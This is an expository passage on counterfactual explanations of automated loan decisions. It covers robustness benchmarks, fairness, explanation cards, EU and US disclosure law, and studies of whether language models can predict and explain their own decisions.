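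RNCE guarantees that a counterfactual stays valid under any change of up to 0.005 in the model's weights. RobX tests whether the current model gives high and steady scores to slightly altered copies of the candidate, and RBR accounts for shifts in the data near the decision boundary. The nearest-case method picks the most similar real case that received the other decision.

The table's four middle columns show the percentage of requests that produced a counterfactual that worked on both the original network and the changed ones, averaged over all eight kinds of change. The last column shows the average change per feature on the credit data, in median absolute deviations.

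| Method | Tumours | Diabetes | Wine | Credit | Distance (credit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 68 | 59 | 60 | 52 | 0.44 |
| Nearest case | 95 | 86 | 82 | 83 | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 53 | 84 | 96 | 94 | 0.36 |
| RBR | 77 | 82 | 76 | 65 | 0.49 |
| ROAR with LIME | 95 | 91 | 68 | 86 | 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | 97 | 99 | 97 | 98 | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.96 |
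| RobX, strict | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.37 |

The methods that were reliable on every dataset required changes from credit applicants at least twice as large as those the ordinary search required. The strict version of RobX required changes three times as large, with no benefit over the balanced version. The nearest-case method required changes almost as large as BetaRCE did, but 17% of its counterfactuals failed after retraining, so here too distance alone did not ensure survival. Large changes are not always necessary, since APΔS combined small changes with high survival on the wine and credit data. Its updates on those datasets had moved the weights further, which may have made the method more conservative.

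ROAR's low score on the wine data comes mostly from its surrogate. Only 73% of ROAR's counterfactuals worked on the original network, though 93% of those also survived the changes. Taken alone, the 93% figure overstates the method's reliability, because it leaves out the 27% of explanations that were already false when ROAR produced them. Running the original model once on each counterfactual would have identified these.

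All eight changes kept the same population, so the benchmark doesn't test how these methods would do after a recession, for example. Even within one population, results depend heavily on how the model is retrained. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) also tested BetaRCE on home-equity credit lines, but retrained the networks on entirely different applicants. Only 79% of BetaRCE's counterfactuals survived, compared with between 93% and 98% for their own method. Their method has no formal guarantee. It looks for realistic cases to which 40 retrained models assign, on average, at least a chosen probability of approval. Raising that probability from 0.7 to 0.9 made the necessary change about 50% larger.

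### Sharing the burden

Robust advice may also require more change from some groups than from others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) prove in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that, if the models are flexible enough to fit any training labels, making a counterfactual more robust means moving it to where favourable labels are more dominant in the data. These regions usually reflect what the majority does. If most borrowers who repaid Ana's bank had high incomes and only a few relied on savings, a robust search would tend to recommend a higher income, even if saving were easier for her. On most of the paper's datasets, higher survival rates came with larger gaps between groups in how much people had to change.

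They trace this to the assumption that the bank may deploy any model it likes and that applicants must protect themselves against all of them. They propose that the bank train several equally good models and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a randomly chosen model would approve Ana with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* independently drawn models would approve her is

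> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an applicant has a 50% chance of approval from one model, she has an 87.5% chance that at least one of three models would approve her, and a 99.9% chance with ten. Developers often train many models anyway before choosing one, so the extra work may be small.

However, the formula is for one person, and the bank must use the same model for everyone. If it chooses a model that keeps its promise to Ana, it may break its promise to someone else. In experiments on 36 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues had the developer choose from 10 or 100 models. Having this choice helped most where a moderate share of the old advice would have remained valid anyway, and made little difference where almost none would have. The commitment also binds only one bank, whereas an applicant who follows robust advice may have a better chance with other lenders too.

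Choosing among models is less likely to help when the advice has changed the data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a model that treats activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a sign of programming ability. If many applicants use tools to increase their activity, it stops being a sign of ability, and a retrained model will learn to ignore it. The paper calls an explanation *performatively valid* if people who act on it get the decision they want from the best model for the resulting data.

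Ana's savings counterfactual could fail this test. Suppose the bank tells hundreds of people that savings of 15 would have been enough, and many of them borrow the money from relatives for a week. Savings would then predict repayment less well, and the bank would have a good reason to stop relying on savings. Ana might honestly save 20 and still be refused. No margin above the old threshold would protect her, and all the accurate new models might reject her application.

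### Instability and faithfulness

These failures show that a counterfactual is unreliable as a promise, but they don't show that it was unfaithful. The bank's letter was about the model that refused Ana. That model would have approved her with an income of 40, and anyone with a saved copy can still confirm it. Once the threshold is 41, a letter saying that 40 is enough would be false, so a faithful explanation has to change with the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* attributes unstable explanations to the surrogates that produce them, but Ana's counterfactual changed because the model changed, with no surrogate involved.

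The same reasoning applies to two models that the bank might have trained on the same day. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that two equally accurate models can give different explanations for the same prediction, and questions how trustworthy explanations are as a result. But it defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's actual predictive behaviour, and by that definition both explanations can be faithful, each to its own model. Ana may even learn less about the current model from a robust counterfactual. The second bank would have approved her with an income of 46.4, but she could not learn from this that 43 was enough.

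Instability is a bigger problem for the reason Ana takes from the letter. She will probably assume that the bank had grounds for drawing the line at 40, for example because people who earn 39 default more often. If different random starting weights would have put the line at 41, or leaving one past borrower out of the records would have moved it, the data don't support that exact figure. The counterfactual still describes the model accurately, but the exact cutoff is due to chance. Her refusal itself may depend less on chance, since new starting weights changed fewer than 5% of predictions in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark. It would be more troubling if retraining replaced income with another feature. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes results suggesting that networks can learn different representations of the data under different training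 conditions, and that their explanations differ as a result. The bank could test the counterfactual by retraining its model a few dozen times and counting how many versions would approve Ana with an income of 40.

Publishing a readable rule would not solve this, because its threshold can also move from 40 to 41. Rudin acknowledges that critics of decision trees often complain that a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. She regards this instability as an advantage. She suspects it arises because many different models are almost equally good, which would let an expert pick the most interpretable one, or add further requirements, without losing accuracy. She notes that not everyone who works on interpretability agrees.

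Her argument concerns the person who chooses a model, whereas Ana has already followed the previous model's advice for a year. But the bank could use the same freedom for Ana's benefit. According to *Allocation Multiplicity*, researchers can list every near-optimal model for some simple model types, including decision trees trained with a penalty on size. A bank that used such trees could search the whole list for a readable one consistent with the advice in its old letters, rather than searching only the 10 or 100 models it happened to train.

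## What recipients infer and what the law requires them to be told

Even if the bank never retrains its model, its letter can be true and still mislead Ana. The letter describes a single application, with an income of 40, savings of 9 and debt of 12. She is unlikely to have exactly those figures when she applies again. For example, she may earn 43 and have spent some of her savings. To plan, she has to guess how the model treats applications similar to the one in the letter.

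### Guesses about similar applications

Günther and colleagues' paper on explanation cards describes three assumptions a recipient might make about a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, which would get her there at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is older and earns more. She may also assume that others in their early thirties with a similar salary and a small balance would need about $10,000 more too.

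Each guess corresponds to a condition on the model's score *f*. The model approves any applicant whose score is at least *t*. In these conditions, *x* is the applicant's own input, *x*′ is the counterfactual and *z* is any other input.

- Monotonicity: increasing feature *j* beyond its value in the counterfactual never loses the approval. In symbols, *f*(*x*′ + *λe*ⱼ) ≥ *t* for every *λ* ≥ 0, where *e*ⱼ raises feature *j* by one unit and leaves the others alone.
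- Stability of the counterfactual: there is a box around *x*′, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which *f*(*z*) ≥ *t* everywhere. The limits can be infinite.
- Stability around the input: there is a box around *x* in which the model refuses everyone but would approve each of them after the same change. In symbols, *f*(*z*) < *t* ≤ *f*(*z* + *x*′ − *x*).

Ana's closest counterfactual fails both stability conditions. The box around it has to extend a little in every direction, but the model would refuse her at an income of 39.9. A counterfactual just past the threshold does better. If the bank's letter gave an income of 41, the box would contain every application with an income above 40 and debt below 20, whatever the savings. The same raise of 7 would also work for everyone with an income between 33 and 40, savings below 15 and debt below 20, but not for a neighbour who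 earns 30.

Ana's guesses are nearly right because the bank's rule is simple. To show how such guesses can fail, Günther and colleagues trained two models on Californian census data to predict whether a person has a high income. They plotted the predictions for two features and held the others at their median values. One model was a decision tree that applies at most ten tests to each person, and all three guesses hold for the counterfactual they show. The other was a random forest of 20 trees, and all three guesses fail. Raising one feature beyond the counterfactual's value brings back the unfavourable prediction, and so do small changes around the counterfactual. The suggested change also stops working for someone whose figures are slightly different. Each tree in a forest has different thresholds, so the majority vote can switch back and forth several times as a single feature increases.

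Random forests are a common choice for this kind of data, and someone who has only the letter can't tell which sort of boundary the bank's model has. The bank can find out, so Günther and colleagues want it to do so and print the result on the card.

### How to compute a card's region

With a decision tree, the computation is short, because each endpoint, or *leaf*, is a box of inputs with the same decision. The bank proceeds as follows:

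1. Find the leaf that contains the counterfactual. This is the region in which the advice remains valid.
2. Shift that box back by the suggested change. The shifted box contains everyone whom the change would bring into the approved leaf.
3. Keep the part of the shifted box that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf. The model refuses everyone in this part now and would approve them all after the same change.

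Suppose the bank's tree checks debt, then income, then savings, and the letter gives a counterfactual income of 41. That counterfactual falls in a leaf for incomes of at least 40 and debt of at most 20. Subtracting the raise of 7 lowers the leaf's minimum income to 33. Ana's own leaf covers incomes below 40, savings below 15 and acceptable debt. A raise of 7 would help the people in her leaf whose incomes are at least 33.

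On the card for the German applicant without savings, this last step produces a paragraph about other applicants who get the same refusal and advice, namely those younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks saved. The advice on a second card, for the census data, is for someone with a bachelor's degree to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. She can work more hours than that, but the advice holds only if her education stops at a master's degree, and few people would guess that a doctorate might change the result.

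The leaf guarantees approval inside its box, but the model may also approve applications outside it. If the bank's tree split on savings before income, the leaf with Ana's counterfactual would contain only savings below 15. Her card would then state that the advice is valid as long as her savings stay below 15. That is true, but she could easily take it as a warning against saving, although savings of 20 would get her the loan whatever her income. The German applicant may draw a similar conclusion about opening a checking account, since the limit on his card marks only where a leaf ends, and the model may still approve him beyond it. Two trees that make identical decisions can therefore produce different cards, which cannot happen with the counterfactual alone. A bank could reduce the problem by joining neighbouring leaves that also approve.

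For a complicated model, the region may be tiny. Günther and colleagues accept this because the card would at least show the applicant that the advice has almost no margin. Adding the region also makes a counterfactual informative by the measure in their 2025 theorem, even if the model could be any continuous function.

They use examples to argue that people make the three guesses, and leave it to later studies to find out how often this happens and whether cards help. They do cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and others as evidence that people find counterfactuals easier to understand when they cover a region instead of a single point.

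### Turning a feature into an action

A card can show Ana which other features matter, but not which of them will change when she acts. Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations implicitly assume, among other things, that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and that everything else stays the same while she does it. This is sometimes reasonable, as when someone who needs fewer lines of credit cancels a credit card. The assumption is harder to defend for income, because Ana could ask for a raise, work more hours or find a new job, and each of these affects other features differently.

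Their main example is a lender that considers both income and length of employment. Suppose the lender adds an applicant's income to twice her years in her current job and approves totals of at least 50. Ana earns 34 and has been in her job for five years, so her total is 44 and the lender refuses her. The counterfactual "With an income of 40 you would have got the loan" is valid. But if she moves to a job that pays 42, her years of employment drop to zero, her total is 42, and the lender refuses her again. If she stays for two more years and her pay rises to 36, her total is 50 and she gets the loan with a third of the increase given in the counterfactual. The figure of 40 is therefore too low if she changes jobs and higher than she needs if she stays.

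Since the letter didn't indicate that length of employment counts, Ana could undo her progress without knowing it. And if six more months in the same job would be enough, spending those months working for a raise makes little sense, unless the applicant needs the money at once and can change jobs immediately.

Advice that helps someone get a loan may conflict with their other goals. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance has a good reason to ignore a lender's suggestion to stay in their current job. A higher income is useful for much more than getting a loan, so it may be worth pursuing even when another change would be easier. To account for such goals, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues object that collecting this information would undermine the autonomy that the explanation was meant to support.

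They add three assumptions about the model: it stays the same over time, moving further in the suggested direction always helps, and there are only two outcomes. Retraining can break the first. The second fails if a model favours people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed for five or more, because an applicant who waits too long would miss her chance. The third fails when lenders also set interest rates. A borrower may learn that a higher income would have got her a loan without learning that this loan carries a high rate, or that paying off debt would have got her a cheaper one. The lender chooses which loan the counterfactual is about, and it could choose the most profitable.

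The output claim can still be true, but hardly anyone can change one feature of their life without changing others. The more closely the features depend on each other, the less the exact statement helps a person decide what to do.

### From the model to causes in the world

People can also read a counterfactual as a claim about cause and effect outside the model. Psychologists have long found that counterfactuals and causal judgments are linked. In one study, people read about a runner with a sprained ankle who took a painkiller, became tired and lost a race. They blamed the painkiller more when they knew that an alternative would not have made her tired than when they knew that it would have.

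Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions can skew lay users' intuitions about causes. In their first experiment, 93 people in Britain and Ireland advised a fictional friend, Tom, on how to increase his salary. They considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as an office plant, have no obvious connection with pay, and some, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from high pay than to cause it.

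Tešić and Hahn randomly assigned participants to three groups of 30 to 32. The first group heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third learned this too and also received a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would expect people with the factor to earn more and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary.

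The group shown counterfactuals gave significantly higher recommendations than either other group, while the prediction alone made no significant difference. The effect appeared for the seven less plausible factors taken together, but not for education and choice of sector, which people already recommended strongly. The counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations affected beliefs about causes, not just about correlation.

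Each group had about 30 people, so the lack of a significant difference in the second kind of belief is weak evidence that the groups did not differ. The effect on recommendations was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation. Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered.

They therefore repeated the experiment with 271 people and added a possible remedy, a note shown to half of the participants explaining that correlation does not show causation. In the group with counterfactuals, the note added that the explanations described correlations the system had found, not what actually raises salaries. The note appeared on a separate page and again before the questions.

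Without the note, counterfactuals again led to higher recommendations. With the note, the counterfactual group's recommendations were significantly lower and no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The note made no significant difference in the other groups. So a short warning can reduce the mistake, at least when people see it just before they answer. The study didn't test whether people would remember the warning months later, when they might act on the advice.

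The experiment isolates the inference from model to world unusually well, because Tom wants a higher salary and changing the system's prediction would not raise it. Ana wants the bank to approve her loan, and the model decides that. If she truthfully enters a higher income and her other figures stay the same, the model will approve her whether or not income affects repayment. She would make Tom's mistake only if she concluded that raising her income to 40 would make her better able to repay, or that saving 15 makes people more reliable. Ana instead needs a warning that other features may change along with her income.

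### European data protection law

European law gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as not creditworthy.

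An Austrian court had ordered the company to explain how it scored a customer, and a second court, in Vienna, had to decide what the company must disclose to comply. The expert appointed by the second court wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the company's explanation.

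The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that a person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The main purpose of the right is to let her give her view of the decision and contest it, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

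For credit profiling like this, the Court of Justice added that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told the person profiled how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it gives banks some support for using them. But the Court left that decision to the national court, and the person must still be told which data the system used. Ana's letter mentions only her income, while the bank's model also used her savings and debt, so on a natural reading the letter alone would not be enough. Counterfactuals that covered all three features would come closer to meeting the requirement.

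The words "actually applied" also exclude the surrogate that cites home ownership, even if it reproduces every decision in the bank's files. They don't clearly entitle Ben to know whether he failed the debt check or the other one, since the Court did not require an account of every step. The ruling requires an outline of the model's logic and allows true counterfactuals to convey it. A rule as short as the one Ana's bank uses would probably meet the standard more easily than any set of counterfactuals.

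Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Someone other than the bank may therefore get the information needed to check a counterfactual.

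The right covers decisions that software makes alone, but a company cannot always avoid it by buying a score from someone else. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the same court decided in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, could also help loan applicants when an officer uses a score to help make the decision. As Günther and colleagues summarize it, people can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only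 where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the individual decision, not of the model's general logic. A counterfactual could describe part of what decided Ana's case, but not how the loan officer used the score. It might also leave out a main element of the decision, since her savings were as much a part of the refusal as her income.

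Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists no exception for Article 86, so the right formally applies already. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and most of the duties attached to them. For credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it is uncertain how much an applicant can demand before then.

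Banks that already use such systems may have longer to comply. Under another amended provision, if a high-risk system is already in service when those rules start, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. The wording suggests that this limit also covers the duty to explain. If so, Ana might have no claim under Article 86 until her bank significantly changes its system's design.

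### Specific reasons in American credit law

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals for much longer. According to Barocas and colleagues, the rules in 2019 required a lender to give the applicant specific reasons, in practice no more than four, such as "length of employment" or insufficient income for the amount requested. The lender had to disclose the actual reasons and could not omit any principal factor. It did not have to explain how or why a factor had counted against the applicant, so it could cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

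The rules did not define "principal reason" exactly, but the official commentary suggested two ways to identify one. A lender could compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Neither method calculates the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

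The results can differ from a counterfactual even for a simple model. The second bank's linear model counts income and savings double and subtracts debt, so Ana gets 68 points for income and 18 for savings, and loses 12 for debt. Suppose the people who only just pass average 36 in income, 16 in savings and 12 in debt, which gives them 72, 32 and −12 points. Ana is 4 points behind them on income and 14 behind on savings, so the principal reason is her savings. But as before, her closest counterfactual by the MAD distance changes only her income.

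Barocas and colleagues trace this to a difference in purpose. Principal reasons show an applicant what counted most against her, even if she can't change it, while counterfactuals tend to select what is easiest to change. This matters in anti-discrimination law because a counterfactual can leave out race even when the decision depended on it.

The American duty, as they describe it, is therefore to give the reasons for one decision. It does not require an explanation of the model's logic, and a true counterfactual does not automatically satisfy it. The letter from Ana's original bank leaves out her low savings, so a notice listing "insufficient income" and "insufficient savings" would come closer to compliance, even without any figures.

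## Counterfactuals stated by language models

Ana's bank could also use a language model to decide on loans. Its software would write her figures into a paragraph, ask the model whether to approve the application, and act on the reply. If Ana wanted to know what would have changed the decision, the bank could ask the model that too, and it might answer, "With an income of 38, I would have approved it."

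This answer predicts what the model would do with an income of 38. It has the same form as the counterfactuals in the bank's letters, but nobody has run the model on that application, so the prediction can be wrong. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that such answers come from introspection. They argue that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its decision, without access to information about how it reached that decision.

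### Testing the prediction

Researchers test these predictions in three steps:

1. Give the model an input and record its answer.
2. Ask it to edit the input so that it would answer differently, often with the smallest edit possible.
3. Give it the edited input in a fresh session, with nothing from the earlier conversation, and see whether the answer changes.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) uses a school arithmetic problem to show how a language model's counterfactual can fail. A box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then another 2 pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the total. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered that the final weight is 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model raised the first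 weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and in a fresh session the model answered 26. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have made 25 correct.

They tested seven open models on six datasets, at first simply asking for an edit. When the task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, six of the seven models produced edits that worked in 84% to 99% of cases. On arithmetic problems, no model succeeded in more than 13%. Arithmetic is harder because the edit has to produce one particular number, and the models had to answer without showing any working. The researchers then asked each model to identify the parts of the problem behind its answer and change only those. This raised one model's success rate on arithmetic from 0% to more than 70%, but none of the others got above 10%.

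With the simple request, the same model's success rate on arithmetic was 0% in a fresh session and 86% when the earlier conversation was still in its context. That conversation includes the number the edit was supposed to produce, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. The fresh session is the relevant test because a new applicant with the figures in Ana's counterfactual would arrive without any such conversation.

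### Edits that work and edits that are small

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured whether the edits were as small as possible. They used three simple tasks, which were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, a house costs over $1.5 million, or a patient has heart disease. Each task had only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run every model on every input and look up the closest counterfactual.

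They first asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, for any edit that would change their answer. Then they asked for the smallest such edit and explained how they would measure distance. The table gives averages over the seven models. The excess is how much farther a valid edit went than the closest counterfactual, as a percentage of the greatest distance possible in the task.

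| Task | Any edit: valid (%) | Excess (%) | Smallest edit: valid (%) | Excess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97 | 13 | 36 | 2 |
| House prices | 96 | 36 | 20 | 3 |
| Heart disease | 98 | 36 | 27 | 2 |

The high success rates for unrestricted edits are weak evidence that the models can predict their own behaviour. When o3 had to make a house expensive, 46% of its edits described the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone could guess that a model would price that house above $1.5 million. Such a counterfactual is true but of little help, like telling Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 94.

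Finding the smallest edit requires locating the point where the model's answer switches, and the models usually made edits too small to reach it. Even o3's edits switched the answer in only 32% to 50% of cases, depending on the task. On average, 15% of the edits exactly matched a closest counterfactual.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. On the income task, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so its decisions there were not too erratic to predict. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, picked the closest of four options at least 98% of the time, so the distance measure was not too hard for them. When the researchers read 30 of one reasoning model's written workings, they found that it never tried to predict its own answer and wrote about the decision boundary as if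 it belonged to some other model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

The exact closest counterfactuals for all seven models could be found only in the lookup table built by running the models. Asking the models took much less computation but usually gave the wrong answer. Ordinary text has far too many possible edits to test them all, though anyone can still test a particular one.

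### Results from 2026

Larger models predict the effect of their own edits better, at least within two older families of open models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer in 4% of cases, and the largest model's did in 89%. Across all the tests, doubling a model's size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. The edits kept most of the original text, but the study couldn't establish whether smaller edits would have worked, so it doesn't show that large models escape the trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit small.

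Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make the edits look better while making them less reliable. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its answer, then changed only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share of changes made to words that human annotators had marked as relevant rose from 54% to 60%, but the share of edits that changed the model's answer fell from 94% to 83%.

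Models had lower success rates on medical questions. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make a small, realistic change to an exam case so that a different answer would be correct. One successful edit doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the right dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. A failed edit changed a patient's sex, but the model's answer stayed the same. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. The best model answered 87% of the original questions correctly but produced valid changes for only 63%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because another language model also had to judge each change plausible and limited.

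The strongest model in the 2025 study of smallest edits was o3, released in April 2025, and these later studies mostly used older or smaller models. These results therefore don't show whether today's leading models can find their own decision boundaries.

There is evidence on newer models from a different test, which uses explanations in ordinary prose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer questions and explain their answers. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the gain as

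> (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about the models. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

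A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such knowledge in two small models. When they trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, the other model, trained on the same data, predicted that behaviour just as well. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), however, reports that models trained to explain themselves keep track of changes in their behaviour even when the explanations in their training data describe their earlier behaviour.

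The bank doesn't need to settle this dispute for a counterfactual that someone can test. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model could run the changed prompt instead of asking for a prediction. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model revise its edits repeatedly, using feedback that includes the model's confidence in its answer. This balanced making edits that work with keeping them small better than three earlier methods did. The bank could more simply test each suggested edit in a fresh session and discard those that fail. The remaining edits would be valid however poor the model's self-knowledge, but they might be larger than necessary.

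### When the answer varies between runs

Testing an edit once may not be enough, because language models usually pick each word at random according to probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Similarly, if a bank approved some borderline applicants at random, it could tell Ana only how likely approval would have been.

Suppose the model approves Ana's application in 10% of runs, and in 80% when her income is changed to 40. The counterfactual fact is then that the higher income raises her chance of approval by 70 percentage points. Running each version once would produce a refusal followed by an approval 72% of the time. If income made no difference and the model approved both versions half the time, the same result would still occur in a quarter of such tests.

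The bank therefore has to run each version many times. If it runs each one *n* times and finds approval rates *p* and *p*′, the margin of error for the difference, at 95% confidence, is roughly

> 1.96 × √( [*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*′(1 − *p*′)] / *n* )

With approvals in 3 of 30 runs of one version and 24 of 30 runs of the other, the estimated effect is 70 percentage points, give or take 18. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 runs of each version.

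Karvonen and colleagues used 30 runs to study mistakes that language models make in ordinary use. Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the mistake. The researchers counted a claim that an edit changes a behaviour as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they left out everything in between. A bank would also have to decide how large an increase justifies telling Ana that a higher income would have changed the decision.

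The bank could avoid most of this variation by having the model always choose the most probable word. Mayne and colleagues ran all their models except o3 this way, and found the same trade-off when they allowed random choices. The answer would still depend on how the bank words its question. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output. In the test with 50 rewordings, the answers varied only in a narrow band around the decision boundary, which is where the smallest edits end up. A counterfactual about a language model therefore holds for one wording of the question, and the bank would have to keep that wording along with the model.

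### Checking claims about another model

A language model can also explain the decisions of a different model. It might run SHAP and a counterfactual search on the bank's model and turn the results into a readable letter. The letter could contain errors from the tools as well as causes that the language model made up. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, FAX, that checks a draft explanation against the model it describes.

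For these checks, they use tools they call *inherently faithful*. A tool qualifies if running the model can show whether the tool's central claim is true, and if the explanation uses the result of that run instead of an inference from a surrogate. One of their two tools edits an input and reports the model's decision on it. The other is MACE, Karimi and colleagues' exact search, whose counterfactuals they accept only after checking that the model's decision changes as required. SHAP doesn't qualify, because no single run of the model can show whether a feature's average share is right.

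FAX checks a draft in four steps:

1. Split it into separate claims about the model's behaviour.
2. Mark the claims that rest only on tools such as SHAP or on the language model's general knowledge, or that don't fit the facts of the case.
3. Plan up to three tests for each marked claim, preferably ones in which the claim predicts what the model will do.
4. Run the tests and label each claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

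The language model then rewrites the explanation. It can keep corroborated claims, but it must remove or correct refuted ones and either leave out inconclusive ones or express them with uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on programs that play Crafter, a game about gathering resources and surviving. They trained three programs, rewarding one for finding diamonds, one for collecting items and one for avoiding attacks on monsters. A draft explanation might be that a program made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, this refutes the explanation.

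A language model reads each explanation and writes five predictions, each giving a change to the game state and the action the program should then take. The researchers run the program on the changed states, and the explanation's score is the share of correct predictions. FAX averaged 0.46 over 41 scenarios. The best alternative, which displayed the tools' results without a language model, scored 0.20. FAX without its checks scored 0.17, and asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running tests gave 0.18. When both started from the same drafts, FAX beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

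### Exact tools and a score of 0.46

The tools give exact results only for the states on which they run the program, while the score depends on predictions about other states. A similar test at Ana's original bank would confirm that the model refuses her at an income of 34 and approves her at 40. A reader told that her income mattered might predict approval at 38, or at 40 with debt of 22. Both predictions would be wrong, even though the explanation is true. Kim and colleagues point out that 0.46 is not the share of true statements in the explanations.

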